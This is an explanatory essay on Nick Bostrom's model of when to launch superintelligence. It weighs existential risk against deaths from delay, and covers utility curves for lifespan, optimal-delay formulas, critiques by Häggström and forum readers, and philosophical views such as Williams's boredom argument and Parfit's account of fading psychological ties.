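# Diminishing returns to longer life and the weight of future people when existential risk is traded against delay

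## The choice between risk and delay, and what diminishing returns mean

Some technologies could give people far longer and better lives, but could also kill everyone if they went wrong. If more preparation would lower the danger, whoever controls such a technology must choose between going ahead now, which exposes everybody alive to the full risk, and waiting, which reduces the risk but means that more people die of heart disease, cancer and old age before they can benefit. Philosophers call the danger an existential risk, a term that covers both human extinction, which is easier to put into numbers, and a permanent loss of most of humanity's potential.

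The main models of the trade-off are about superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) compares the choice to heart surgery. The patient may die on the operating table, but without the operation she runs a small risk of death each day, and the risk adds up. She can also wait for a better surgeon, if she thinks one is coming and that she will live that long. Bostrom objects to the common comparison with Russian roulette because someone who declines to play roulette is safe, whereas people who decline superintelligence go on ageing and dying, at a rate of about 170,000 a day.

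At 170,000 deaths a day, about 62 million people die in a year. That is roughly 0.75% of the people now alive, so on a bare count of deaths, a year's delay is as bad as adding 0.75 percentage points to the risk of extinction. This count is crude because it gives the death of a 90-year-old the same weight as the death of a 5-year-old, and because it leaves out how much the survivors stand to gain, which depends partly on diminishing returns.

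Suppose a person is 33 and can expect 40 more years, for a life of 73 in all. These are close to Bostrom's figures for the average person alive today. If the technology succeeds, she can expect about 1,400 more years. If it fails, she dies at once. Bostrom gets the 1,400 from the death rate of healthy people in their early twenties in rich countries, about 0.07% a year. If that rate never rose with age, average remaining life would be 1/0.0007 years, or a little over 1,400. The 40 and the 1,400 are both averages over many possible dates of death. Treating them as fixed lengths simplifies the arithmetic but introduces some error where a curve bends sharply.

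### Four curves

A utility curve over lifespan shows how good a life of a given length, or a given number of further years, is for the person who lives it. Returns diminish when each further year adds less value than the year before. To make decisions under uncertainty, we also need a rule for weighing possible outcomes, and the orthodox one is expected utility theory. Under this theory, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory*, a person should prefer the option with the greatest expected value, which is the sum of each outcome's value multiplied by its probability.

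Write u(L) for the value of L further years and x for the probability of catastrophe. Never going ahead is worth u(40). Going ahead now is worth (1 − x) · u(1,400) + x · u(0). The two are equal when

x = [u(1,400) − u(40)] / [u(1,400) − u(0)],

and this x is the acceptable risk, the highest probability of catastrophe at which going ahead is still at least as good as never doing so.

| Curve | u(L) | 40 more years | 1,400 more years | Acceptable risk |
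|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | L | 40 | 1,400 | 97% |
| Power, γ = 0.26 | L^0.74 | 15.3 | 213 | 93% |
| Logarithmic, counted from age 33 | ln((33 + L)/33) | 0.79 | 3.77 | 79% |
| Saturating, τ = 50 | 1 − exp(−L/50) | 0.55 | 1.00 | 45% |

On the linear curve, 1,400 years are worth 35 times as much as 40. The power curve, which economists call constant relative risk aversion (CRRA), makes value proportional to years raised to the power 1 − γ. It is linear when γ = 0, and a higher γ means faster diminishing returns. Bostrom's middle setting, taken from health economics, is γ = 0.26, at which the 1,400th further year is still worth about 40% as much as the 40th. On the logarithmic curve, the case γ = 1, it is worth about 5% as much. On the saturating curve it is worth practically nothing, because value approaches a ceiling, and τ sets how soon. With τ = 50, 250 more years give a person 99%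 of all the value that further life could offer her.

Mildly diminishing returns to longer life hardly change the acceptable risk. It falls below 50% only if the value of a longer life nearly stops rising beyond some level, and that level matters a good deal. With τ = 100 instead of 50, the 33-year-old should accept a risk of up to 67%.

The logarithmic row counts from age 33 because taking the plain logarithm of further years would give immediate death a value of minus infinity. The plain logarithm is 3.7 for 40 further years and 7.2 for 1,400, but it falls without limit as further years approach zero. Any chance of immediate death, however small, would then make a gamble's expected value minus infinity. A person with that curve would refuse a one-in-a-billion risk of death for any prize, and to be consistent she would have to avoid everyday risks such as crossing a road. Power curves with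 γ above 1 have the same defect, but those with γ below 1 avoid it because zero raised to a positive power is zero.

The usual fix is to start the curve above zero, and the number of years already lived is a natural starting point. Death at 33 then has the value of a 33-year life, which is low but finite. However, the acceptable risk can depend heavily on the starting point. With the logarithmic curve, it drops from 79% to 49% if the curve starts from 1 instead of 33, which means taking the logarithm of one plus the further years. The power curve is less sensitive. If γ stays at 0.26 and years are counted from birth, the acceptable risk rises from 93% to 95%. The starting point doesn't affect the result for the saturating curve, because moving it multiplies every difference in value between outcomes by the same factor, which cancels.

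### Two reasons to refuse a coin flip

Bostrom uses a coin flip to motivate the idea of diminishing returns to longer life. Heads doubles a person's remaining life and tails kills her immediately. He thinks few people would accept, and that many would still refuse if heads also came with $10,000 or an extra year of life.

For the 33-year-old, heads means 80 more years. If every year counts equally, the flip is worth exactly as much as the 40 years she already has, so she should accept if offered anything more. On the power curve with γ = 0.26, heads would have to give her more than about 102 years for her to accept, and on the logarithmic curve more than about 128. On the saturating curve with τ = 50, no number of years is enough, because 40 years already give her 0.55 of the maximum possible value, and a 50% chance of the maximum is worth only 0.50.

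All this assumes that she refuses because the later years are worth less to her. She might instead refuse because she dislikes staking her life on a coin toss. Expected utility theory represents both reasons in the same way, by the curvature of her utility function, and philosophers have long objected to this. *What Is Risk Aversion?* (Stefánsson and Bradley, 2017) retells a story by Bengt Hansson about a professional gambler who owns one copy of a book he loves and turns down an even chance of having three copies or none. A decision analyst concludes that the gambler is averse to risk. The gambler replies that he takes risks for a living, and that a second and third copy would be of almost no use to him.

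Lara Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility, one of the theories surveyed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, separates the two reasons. Under this theory, a person may give less weight to benefits that arrive only in the better outcomes. Suppose Anna thinks every year is as good as the last but weights a benefit by the square of its probability. The flip for 80 years is worth a quarter of 80 to her, or 20 years, so she refuses. Ben doesn't dislike gambles, but he values L further years at the square root of L. The flip is also worth 20 certain years to him. Offered the technology, both accept a risk of up to 83%, and they agree about every gamble between some number of years and immediate death. Yet Anna thinks 1,400 years are worth 35 times as much as 40, while Ben thinks they are worth about six times as much.

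Some economists and decision theorists reply that the difference doesn't matter as long as the curve reproduces people's choices. Stefánsson and Bradley answer that anyone who uses utilities to recommend a policy needs them to exist before the choice. That seems right here, because the difference matters even when there is no gamble. If someone could hand out 1,400 years for certain, either all to one person or 40 each to 35 people, Ben's view of the value of years would give a strong reason to spread them, while Anna's would give none.

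In *Risk Attitude and Time Preference in Health*, Gafni and Torrance (1984) split a person's attitude to health risks into a quantity effect, a gambling effect and a time preference effect, and showed that the overall attitude is their sum. So a γ estimated from choices between gambles can reflect any mixture of these three effects.

### Quality, time and whose lives count

A quality-adjusted life-year, or QALY, is a year of life multiplied by a weight for how good it is, so ten years at a weight of 0.7 make seven QALYs. The weight lets a model count better health or greater comfort along with more time. In *Characterizing QALYs by Risk Neutrality*, Bleichrodt, Wakker and Johannesson (1997) showed that adding up QALYs fits a person's preferences if and only if she is risk-neutral about years of life, meaning she is indifferent between a gamble over years and getting its average for certain.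 The result assumes expected utility, and also that zero years are worth the same in every state of health, which is hard to dispute. Using a plain QALY total therefore means assuming that value rises linearly with years of life. Bostrom applies a power curve to the total, so extra quality has diminishing returns, as extra years do. With γ = 0.26, making all 1,400 years twice as good multiplies their value by 1.67.

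Pure time discounting gives a benefit less weight only because it comes later. At 3% a year, 40 years of life starting now are worth about 23 undiscounted years and 1,400 are worth about 33, so a 35-fold gain shrinks to a 1.4-fold one. For a single stretch of life that starts today, discounting at a constant rate has exactly the shape of the saturating curve, with τ equal to one divided by the rate, so τ = 50 corresponds to 2% a year. This is why, as Bleichrodt and colleagues note, a person who is risk-neutral about discounted years is risk-averse about undiscounted ones. The two ideas differ when the date of a benefit changes. Discounting makes a cure that arrives in 20 years worth less than the same cure today, even to someone who would gain the same number of years from it. Diminishing returns depend on how much life a person has, whatever the date. Bostrom uses both in most of his tables,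 discounting first and then applying diminishing returns, so his curve applies to a range that discounting has already narrowed.

On a person-affecting view, an outcome matters only for how it affects people who exist now or will exist whatever we choose. In a choice about extinction, those are the people now alive, because a catastrophe would prevent anyone else from being born. Extinction is then bad because about eight billion people would lose the rest of their lives. Bostrom adopts this view as a working stance in his 2026 model. In a reply to critics under the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he wrote that he would not argue that the view is correct, and that it may be a component of a more plausible one.

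The impersonal or total view counts everyone's well-being equally, including that of people who will exist only if the choice goes one way. The 8 billion people alive now can expect about 40 more years each, or 320 billion years in total. If a hundred billion people would otherwise live after them for 73 years each, extinction destroys another 7.3 trillion years of life. Nobody knows how many future people there would be, but on this view even a modest guess makes them the larger part of what is at stake.

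### Diminishing returns to what?

In this debate, "diminishing returns" can refer to the years within one life, the consumption within one year, or the number of lives. A value of γ measured for one of these is no evidence about the others, and they shift the balance between risk and delay in different directions.

When diminishing returns apply to years within a life, as in the four curves, people now alive have less to gain from living longer, so they should accept less risk and be readier to wait. On the impersonal view, new people also matter more relative to life extension, because a new person's first 40 years are worth more than the last 40 of a very long life.

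Economists more often mean diminishing returns to consumption, the goods and services a person uses in a year. A second car adds less than the first. Fast diminishing returns to consumption are a reason for caution if the technology would mainly make people richer, but they can favour accepting more risk if it would also let people live longer, since people who already have most of what money can buy gain more from extra time than from extra goods. The economist Charles Jones includes both effects in his models.

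Someone might also hold that returns diminish with the number of lives, so that the first billion people add more to the value of the world than the hundredth billion, much as the first years of a life might matter more than the last. On this view, future people count for less in total, so extinction is worse than eight billion deaths by a smaller margin, and present people's interest in haste carries more weight.

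## Present people first, with every year counted equally

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want a global ban on advanced AI, called their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Bostrom replies that everyone will also die if nobody builds it, most people now alive within a few decades. He argues that superintelligence could change that by curing diseases and reversing ageing soon enough to help many of them. It could also protect them from other dangers, such as engineered pandemics. He takes the person-affecting view and sets aside what he calls arcane considerations, such as the moral status of digital minds and the possibility that we live in a simulation. He then asks which choice gives people now alive the most expected years of life, if every year counts the same.

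### Now or never

Bostrom's simplest model compares launching superintelligence today with never launching it. With 40 years to lose and 1,400 to win, launching gives more years on average when the probability of catastrophe, x, satisfies

x < 1 − 40/1,400 ≈ 97%.

At a risk of 96%, for example, people could still expect 56 years on average (4% of 1,400), which is more than 40.

The general version replaces the 40 and 1,400 years with the constant death rates that produce them: 1/40, or 2.5% a year (call it m0), and about 0.07% (m1). Let q0 and q1 be the quality of a year of life before and after a successful launch. Never launching is then worth q0/m0 QALYs and a successful launch is worth q1/m1, so launching is better when

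x < 1 − (q0 · m1)/(q1 · m0).

Bostrom works out this threshold for two life expectancies and three levels of quality:

| Life expectancy after success | Same quality | Twice as good | Ten times as good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,400 more years | 97.1% | 98.6% | 99.7% |
| 60 more years | 33.3% | 66.7% | 93.3% |

The second row covers the case where superintelligence improves medicine but doesn't stop ageing. People then gain only 20 years, and unless life also gets better, a risk above one in three is too high. So the 97% depends almost entirely on the assumption that success means stopping ageing.

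The threshold also depends on who benefits. A commenter under Bostrom's forum post asked why everyone should expect a longer life, when rich people or rich countries might keep the treatments for themselves. If one person in ten got 1,400 years and the rest kept their 40, the average would be 176 years and the threshold would be 77%. If only one in a hundred did, the average would be about 54 years and the threshold 25%. Even then, nearly all of the gain would go to that 1%, while everybody would bear the risk.

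The exact figure of 1,400 years matters much less. Bostrom considers it conservative because superintelligence could also prevent accidents, infections and suicides, though he told a forum reader that he had picked it "somewhat arbitrarily" to illustrate the point. A life expectancy of 400 years would already give a threshold of 90%, and a million years would only raise the threshold to just under 100%.

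The model also treats failure as immediate death for everyone. Another commenter objected that failure could be worse, for instance if a few people used AI to keep everyone else in permanent servitude. If failure were as bad for each person as success is good, the threshold would fall to 49%. Bostrom, on the other hand, notes that a misaligned superintelligence (one whose goals conflict with ours) might not kill everyone. The 97% threshold applies to the probability of extinction, so the tolerable probability of misalignment could be higher.

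### How long to wait

Usually there is a third option, which is to launch later, when the risk is lower. To find the best date, Bostrom assumes that the risk starts at p0 and falls by a constant percentage each year. If it falls by 10% a year, the continuous rate of decline is r = −ln(0.9) ≈ 0.105, and the risk after t years is p0 · e^(−rt). The number of years a person can expect if the launch happens at time t is

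E(t) = (1 − e^(−m0·t))/m0 + e^(−m0·t) · (1 − p0·e^(−r·t))/m1.

The first term is the years she can expect to live before the launch. The second is her chance of surviving until then, multiplied by the chance that the launch succeeds and by the 1/m1 years that follow success.

Waiting a little longer has a cost and a benefit. The cost is that some people die who would probably have lived for centuries, and the benefit is that the launch is less likely to kill everyone. At the best date the two balance, so the derivative of E(t) is zero. Working that out and cancelling common factors leaves

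p0 · e^(−r·t) = (m0 − m1)/(m0 + r).

The left side is the risk that remains at launch. The rule is therefore to wait until the risk has fallen to the level on the right, and then go ahead. Solving for t gives the optimal delay:

t* = (1/r) · ln[p0(m0 + r)/(m0 − m1)].

If the risk is already at or below that level, the best time to launch is now.

Suppose the risk is 50% today and falls by 10% a year. The right side of the rule is 0.0243/0.1304, or about 19%, and the risk takes 9.4 years to fall to that level. Launching today would give people 700 years on average. Launching after 9.4 years would give them about 910, even though 21% of them would die during the wait.

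That 21% is too high. A constant death rate of 2.5% a year gives the right average remaining life, 40 years, but gets the timing of deaths wrong. Only about 0.75% of people actually die each year, because most people are young or middle-aged and will die decades from now. Over 9.4 years that comes to roughly 7%. The rule for the launch date still works if m0 is the actual death rate at the time of launch. At 0.75% a year, the risk should fall to 6% before launch, which takes about 20 years. At 1% a year, to allow for today's population growing older, it should fall to 8%, which takes about 17. So with realistic death rates, the best delay in this example is nearly twice as long as the one Bostrom gives.

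### Why fast and slow progress both favour an early launch

The next table keeps the 50% initial risk and Bostrom's 2.5% death rate. The waits are also Bostrom's, and the middle column is calculated using the rule above.

| Yearly fall in risk | Launch once risk is at or below | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 93% | None |
| 1% | 69% | None |
| 10% | 19% | 9.4 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 3.9 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.7 years |
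| 99% | 0.5% | 11.9 months |

When safety improves slowly, waiting reduces the risk too little to make up for the deaths in the meantime. If a 50% risk falls by 1% in a year, the launch becomes half a percentage point safer, while 2.5% of the people who could have benefited die. When safety improves very fast, waiting is well worth it, but only briefly, because most of the danger is soon gone. Intermediate rates of progress justify the longest waits. For a starting risk of 50%, the longest is about 9.6 years, when the risk falls by about 8% a year.

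Higher starting risks call for longer delays. For a starting risk of 99%, the best wait is 15.9 years if the risk falls by 10% a year and 35.5 years if it falls by 1%. If the risk stays at 99% forever, it is best never to launch. Bostrom's published results wrongly list 14.3 years for a starting risk of 95% that falls by 1% a year. A forum reader who recoded the model got 31.4 years, and the formula gives the same.

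The rule also explains why people who think only of their own survival should take bigger gambles than humanity as a whole. Binder (2021) presented an earlier model of the same kind in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, and was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity. He added that selfish actors should accept even more risk. Waiting endangers humanity only to the extent that something else might destroy it in the meantime, while an individual might also die of cancer or old age.

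Individuals also differ greatly in when they should want to launch, which an average over the whole population hides. A healthy 20-year-old in a rich country already has the death rate that Bostrom expects after a successful launch, so in the undiscounted model she loses nothing by waiting while her death rate stays that low and safety keeps improving. A seriously ill person with a death rate of 12% a year should want to launch immediately at a risk of 50%, if that risk falls by 10% a year. Bostrom acknowledges this conflict and says that people who are old, sick or poor should generally prefer an earlier date.

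### Discounting and better lives

So far, a year of life in the 31st century has counted as much as one lived now. Bostrom also runs the model with a pure time discount of 3% a year. This discount covers only impatience, because the model already accounts for the chance of dying before a benefit arrives.

A successful launch is then worth about 33 discounted years, and life without superintelligence about 18. The 18 is lower than the 23 for a fixed span of 40 years because people here die at different dates. In the now-or-never choice, the threshold falls from 97% to 44%.

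The rule for the best date becomes p0 · e^(−r·t) = (m0 − m1)/(m0 + ρ + r), where ρ is the discount rate. A higher ρ lowers the risk at which people should launch, so they should wait longer. In the example where a 50% risk falls by 10% a year, the delay only grows from 9.4 to 11.3 years. The effect is much larger when safety improves slowly. If the risk falls by 1% a year, the best choice changes from launching immediately to waiting 29 years.

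Better quality of life after a successful launch has the opposite effect, because it makes success worth more. If life becomes twice as good, the wait falls from 11.3 years to 6.7, and if it becomes ten times as good, the wait falls to 4.1. But however good life becomes, the wait never drops below about 3.6 years. Once life after launch is good enough, nearly all the value a person can expect depends on a successful launch, so the best time to launch is when she has the highest chance of living to see one. If the risk is still falling quickly, launching immediately would lower that chance.

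If life after launch is better than life before it, discounting can also shorten the best delay, because an impatient person wants the better life to start sooner. With life after launch twice as good and the same 50% risk, raising the discount rate from 1.5% to 5% shortens the best delay from 7.7 years to 5.7. With no difference in quality, the same increase lengthens it from 10.4 years to 12.5.

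### A short pause near the end

Bostrom's more detailed model has two phases. The first lasts until someone can build AGI (artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most of what people can do), and the second is a deliberate pause before anyone deploys it widely. He expects safety research to speed up at the start of the second phase, when researchers can study the real system and use it to help them, and to slow down as they run out of easier problems. In one scenario AGI is five years away and the risk falls by 5% a year until then. It then falls at 70% a year for about four months, 25% a year for the next year, and 5% or less after that. If the risk is 50% today, the best pause is 1.3 years, which is long enough to get through the two fast stages. If the decision-maker could also speed up the first phase, it would be best to reach AGI immediately and pause for the same 1.3 years.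 Bostrom sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The risk at launch would be about 20% without the speed-up and 26% with it. These results assume discounting, a doubling of quality of life and mildly diminishing returns, but they depend most on the burst of safety progress, for which Bostrom gives plausible reasons but no measurements.

He also considers the case where nobody knows how dangerous the system is but tests give some information. Letting the launch date depend on the results is then better than fixing it in advance. In the same five-year scenario, with starting risks from 1% to 99% treated as equally likely, testing lengthens the average pause from 1.3 to 3.2 years and lowers the average risk at launch from 20% to 17%.

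### Is 97% a recommendation?

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström, who counts Bostrom among the thinkers who have most influenced his views on AI, calls the focus on people now alive a "deniability clause". By his account, if anyone objects to the reckless conclusions, Bostrom can answer that he was only working out what one moral view implies. Häggström thinks Bostrom is responsible for choosing to publish this analysis now and leaving the one that includes future generations for later.

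As far as the published exchanges show, Bostrom hasn't answered Häggström directly, but he has replied to forum readers who made similar complaints. He said that his earlier papers had mostly worked out what follows from the impersonal view, and that philosophers often examine one view at a time. This is a good defence of the calculations but a weaker defence of how he presents them, because some of his conclusions leave out the condition that they hold only if we ignore future generations. For example, he writes without that qualification that surgery is the appropriate analogy for developing superintelligence. His wording did become more careful in one place. In the PDF he writes that it is "clear" that people's life expectancy is higher if superintelligence comes reasonably soon, while in the forum version he writes "plausible", although both are labelled version 1.0.

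Häggström's second complaint is that the model counts years and well-being but ignores what people want. He expects that most people, if asked what risk of dying in an AI catastrophe they would accept for a chance of living to 1,000, would find the question absurd and would not answer 95%, 20% or even 1%. Bostrom agrees that people care about more than how long they themselves live. He thinks the effects of caring about relatives may roughly cancel out, since grandparents who want their grandchildren to be safe have reason to wait, while grandchildren who want their grandparents to live have reason to hurry. This argument leaves out concern for people not yet born, and much of the disagreement is about them.

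Bostrom's own coin-flip example supports Häggström, who offers no survey. If every year counts equally, a person should give up 40 certain years for a 3% chance of 1,400, because 3% of 1,400 is 42. Bostrom doesn't expect people to accept even a coin flip for double their remaining life. So either most people are wrong about what is good for them, or the linear model leaves out something they have reason to care about.

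Häggström also argues that nobody should launch superintelligence without the informed consent of at least a solid majority of the world's population, and he notes that Bostrom never mentions consent. When a forum critic raised a related point, Bostrom answered that a surgical patient makes the final decision but still benefits from an analysis of the options. He added that the real decision about AI will probably come from processes that are neither morally ideal nor fully legitimate, so it is more useful to ask how people can improve the outcome at the margin. This explains why the calculation is worth doing, but it doesn't answer Häggström, because a launch would impose the risk on people who had refused it, while a patient who agrees to surgery risks only her own life.

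Finally, Häggström fears that policymakers will take the paper literally. He points out that it includes cases where launching immediately is best even at a risk of 95%. In the basic timing model, that result holds only if waiting would not make the launch safer. If the risk fell by 10% a year, the best choice would be to wait 15.5 years. With no safety progress and a discount rate of 3%, it would be never to launch. This sensitivity to assumptions makes literal use of the paper more worrying, because a policymaker could find support for opposite policies in two neighbouring tables.

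Another forum reader objected to the 97% figure by citing one of Bostrom's footnotes, which allows x to stand for the expected share of humanity that dies. On that reading, a 97% chance that everyone dies is equivalent to killing 97% of people for certain so that the other 3% can live for 1,400 years. Almost everyone would find the second plan monstrous. Bostrom replied that it would be highly misleading to call a 97% risk "acceptable" based on the simple model. He said the model shows only that launching raises life expectancy as long as the risk is below that level, and that he included it because some opponents of AI had claimed or implied the opposite. He also thought there might be moral reasons to treat killing people differently from allowing technology to progress, and that the second plan would leave people with extremely unequal lives.

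Those replies are reasonable, but some readers understandably took the 97% as a recommendation. Bostrom titled his table of thresholds "Acceptable AI-risk", and he writes in his abstract that even high probabilities of catastrophe are "often worth accepting". Near the end, however, he writes that the analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy. The figure is best understood as the answer to a narrow question about average years of life.

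### Living longer without superintelligence

The now-or-never model assumes that without superintelligence, people will live only the 40 more years they can expect today. A forum commenter objected that Bostrom models many rates of safety progress in detail but never estimates the chance that ordinary biotechnology will greatly extend life in the next 20 to 40 years. This is a serious gap. If that chance were one in four, and success gave people the same 1,400 years, people would live another 380 years on average without ever launching superintelligence, and the threshold would fall from 97% to 73%. If the chance were one in two, the threshold would fall to 49%.

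More modest medical progress would hardly change the threshold but would lengthen the best delay a lot. If people could expect to live 120 more years without superintelligence, the threshold would still be 91%. But with a constant death rate that gives this life expectancy, the best delay for a 50% risk that falls by 10% a year would double, from 9.4 to about 19 years, because fewer people would die while waiting.

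Bostrom examines better medicine, but only as a variation on his two-phase model. He supposes that death rates fall to the post-launch level as soon as AGI becomes possible. If AGI is five years away and the starting risk is 80%, this lengthens the best pause from 2.2 to 7.4 years, and to 22 years if the discount rate is 1.5% instead of 3%. He notes that the treatments needn't exist yet. If people were confident that ageing would slow by 90% within five years, they could wait 50 years for a much safer launch with about the same risk of dying as they now face over ten years.

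He doubts that this will happen soon. New treatments have to go through clinical trials and then reach billions of people, and progress against ageing has been slow so far. In his replies on the forum, Bostrom agreed that longevity medicine would be a good way to make longer delays worthwhile, and suggested that AI short of superintelligence might speed it up. He took that as another reason to pause late rather than early.

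Commenters also asked about cryonics, which preserves people at very low temperatures after death in the hope that future technology can revive them. If it worked, people who died before the launch could still benefit from it, and waiting would lead to far fewer permanent deaths. Bostrom thinks there is a fair chance that current methods already preserve people well enough for later revival, and may have done so for decades. He sees the obstacle as social, since almost nobody signs up.

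## A full life is enough

Some people think the later years of a very long life would add almost nothing to its value. Bostrom calls one version of this view the "full cup" stance. On this view, a life is like a cup that holds about seventy years. Dying before the cup is full is a misfortune, but someone who lives far beyond seventy is not much better off, because she has already had a full life.

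Bostrom gives four reasons why the stance would favour launching superintelligence later. Success would be worth less, since much of its appeal was the chance to live for centuries. Prioritarians, who hold that a benefit of a given size matters more when it goes to someone worse off, would start to favour the young, who may never reach seventy, over the old, who already have. The young would also have more to lose from an early launch, because it could deprive them of the full life that most of them can otherwise expect. And since the old would have almost nothing to lose, prioritarians would favour the young even more. Bostrom concludes that the best launch date would be significantly later, but he doesn't estimate by how much.

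### How far the acceptable risk falls

On a literal reading of the stance, years of life beyond 73 add no value. The 33-year-old from the earlier examples would reach 73 without the technology. She would gain nothing of value if it succeeded and lose 40 years if it failed, so her acceptable risk is zero.

The exact zero comes from giving her a fixed date of death. Suppose instead that one in five people her age die before 73, on average 15 years short of it. She can then expect 37 of the 40 years that matter, and a technology that guaranteed all 40 would justify a risk of up to 7.5%. An 80-year-old is past the ceiling and has none of the years that matter left to gain or lose, so she should be indifferent to the launch at any level of risk.

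The saturating curve, 1 − exp(−L/τ), is a gentler version. Because 1,400 further years bring almost all the value the curve allows, the acceptable risk is exp(−40/τ), the share of the maximum value not yet reached after 40 years. This is 61% for τ = 80, 37% for τ = 40 and 14% for τ = 20.

These figures assume that life after a successful launch is no better than life now. If it is twice as good, the answer depends on whether the doubling comes before or after the curve is applied. Either 1,400 years count as 2,800 QALYs and the curve applies to that total, or the curve applies to the years alone and the result is doubled.

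| Curve | Same quality | Doubled quality, inside | Doubled quality, outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ = 80 | 61% | 61% | 80% |
| τ = 40 | 37% | 37% | 68% |
| τ = 20 | 14% | 14% | 57% |
| Hard ceiling at 73 | 0% | 0% | 50% |

Doubled quality changes nothing if it is applied inside the curve, because 1,400 years were already enough to reach the ceiling, but it doubles the ceiling if it is applied outside. With τ = 40, success is then worth 2 instead of 1, while 40 ordinary years are still worth 0.63, so the acceptable risk is 1 − 0.63/2, or 68%.

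Bostrom says that a greatly improved quality of life would remain an important benefit on the full-cup stance. That is true only if quality is counted outside the curve, and his own formula counts it inside. The placement matters little for his power curve, which has no ceiling, but for a full-cup supporter it matters more than the choice of τ. Both options are awkward. If quality is counted inside a hard ceiling, someone who has seventy wonderful years is no better off than someone who has seventy ordinary ones. If it is counted outside, seventy years of constant pain fill the cup as completely as seventy good ones, so curing the pain at seventy would be worth nothing.

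The best delay changes much less than the acceptable risk, at least when safety improves quickly. Because the saturating curve works like discounting, the earlier rule for the best launch date still applies, with ρ = 1/τ. If the 50% risk falls by 10% a year and quality doesn't change, the best wait is 9.4 years when every year counts equally, 11 years for τ = 40 and 12.5 years for τ = 20. If the risk falls by only 1% a year, the best wait is zero when every year counts equally, 21 years for τ = 40 and 56 years for τ = 20. Random dates of death also raise the now-or-never thresholds, for example from 37% to 49%, because people who would otherwise die early have more to gain.

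Bostrom also tried a saturating curve as a check on his power curve. With a 3% discount rate, doubled quality and the same 50% risk, the best wait was 7.4 years, compared with 8.4 for the power curve and 6.7 for no curve. This is only a weak test of the view that a full life is enough, because the saturating curve was mild and he applied it to years he had already discounted. At 3%, even 1,400 years of doubled quality come to only about 65 discounted QALYs, too few to bring a mild curve near its ceiling.

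### Bostrom's reply

Bostrom rejects the full-cup stance because he thinks people confuse being old with the problems that now come with it. Old people often have several illnesses at once, as well as pain, loneliness and the feeling of being a burden, so it's no surprise that many people don't want extra years like that. But that reluctance would show only that we gain little from living past seventy in present conditions. If people and their friends and families got their health and youth back, he sees no reason why a year should lose its value just because seventy others came before it.

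He adds that old people themselves often disagree with the stance. In a 1998 study by Tsevat and colleagues, more than two-thirds of hospital patients aged 80 or over would give up at most one month of a remaining year to spend the rest in excellent health. Relatives and others who answered for them expected them to give up more. A year later, the surviving patients would give up even less. This is good evidence against a ceiling at seventy, since these patients valued their time even when they were ill. But they were asked about trading time for health, not whether the 81st year was worth as much as the 41st, and we can't infer much about the 500th from their answers.

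The reply is also incomplete. It explains why people might wrongly believe that later years are worthless, but the value of a longer life could level off for reasons unrelated to illness.

### Boredom in good health

The best-known such reason comes from Bernard Williams, who argued in *The Makropulos Case* (1973) that it is good that we are not immortal. The title comes from a play by Karel Čapek about Elina Makropulos, who drinks an elixir that stops her ageing. In Williams's telling, she has been 42 for 300 years. Everything has become joyless to her, and she refuses another dose and dies. The Philosophers' Magazine's *Life Is Good* stresses that Williams meant his conclusion to hold even in favourable physical circumstances like hers, so Bostrom's point about the ills of old age does not affect the argument.

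Williams distinguishes two kinds of desire. Some are conditional on staying alive. A person can want food, shelter or pain relief for as long as she lives without wanting to go on living. Others, such as wanting to finish a book or see her children grow up, give her a reason to live. He calls these categorical desires, and which ones she can have depends on her character. He argues that, given enough time, everything that could happen and make sense to someone with that character will have happened to her, and her categorical desires will run out. She might avoid this by becoming a very different person, but then it's unclear whether the later life would still be hers, or why it should appeal to her now.

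Fischer and Mitchell-Yellin (2014), in *Immortality and Boredom*, reply that Williams and his allies seem to picture our projects as books in a large but finite library, but people keep writing new novels, and an old one can offer something new to a reader who has lived longer. They also repeat Fischer's 1994 distinction between pleasures that exhaust themselves and those, such as good food, music and sex, that are repeatable if we space them out. They quote Corliss Lamont, who still loved water after drinking it for 62 years. They find it remarkably pessimistic to assume that anyone would run out of reasons to live after only 300 years, and they agree with Connie Rosati that how long those reasons last depends on the person, since some people find nearly everything interesting.

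Their example of medical research fits badly with superintelligence. They argue that it could keep people busy forever because new diseases will keep appearing, but a technology that cures all diseases would end that project, and it might end physics research too. Friendship, art and the repeatable pleasures would remain.

Their reply is strong against a ceiling but weaker against diminishing returns. Fischer claims only that a life of comfort and regular pleasures would still give someone a reason to go on, and he says it would lack much of what we care about most. A year can be worth living and still be worth much less than an earlier one. But even this modest claim is almost enough to justify accepting a large risk. If every year after 73 is worth a twentieth of an ordinary year, the 33-year-old's 1,360 extra years are worth 68 ordinary ones, and her acceptable risk is 63% instead of zero.

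Gorman defends a weaker version of Williams's argument. Some people with unusual psychological features might enjoy an immortal life, but nobody has good reason to bet on being one of them. How bad the bet is depends on whether people can end their lives, as Elina could by refusing the elixir. If the 33-year-old had one chance in twenty of enjoying all 1,400 years, and otherwise lost interest at 73 and could end her life then, her acceptable risk would again be 63%. If she couldn't end her life, centuries of misery might outweigh the good years, and her acceptable risk could be zero.

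The bigger problem with using Williams to support the full-cup stance is that his example, Elina, is 342. If the 33-year-old enjoyed every year until that age and none afterwards, she would have 309 good years ahead and her acceptable risk would be 87%. If the value of each year instead declined steadily to zero at 342, the figure would be 76%. Boredom would have to remove all value by the age of 113 to bring it down to 50%. In the same essay, Williams also argued that death is normally an evil, because most people who die still have categorical desires. So he gives a serious reason to doubt that 1,400 healthy years are worth 35 times as much as 40, but hardly any reason to think that a second seventy years would be worthless.

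### Weaker ties to a distant self

Another argument is that a person has little reason now to care about her later years, even if they might be wonderful. Derek Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that what matters in survival is psychological ties, such as memories, intentions and traits of character, rather than identity as such. These ties fade over time, so a woman of 33 has many ties to herself at 43, fewer to herself at 73 and perhaps almost none to herself at 900. Parfit thought that she could reasonably care less about her distant future for this reason.

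Jeff McMahan built on this in *The Ethics of Killing* (2002), arguing that the strength of someone's present interest in a future benefit depends both on the size of the benefit and on how closely she is tied to the later self who will receive it. This helps him explain why death may be less bad for a newborn than for a 20-year-old, even though the newborn has more years to lose. The full-cup stance can't explain this, because a newborn's cup is empty.

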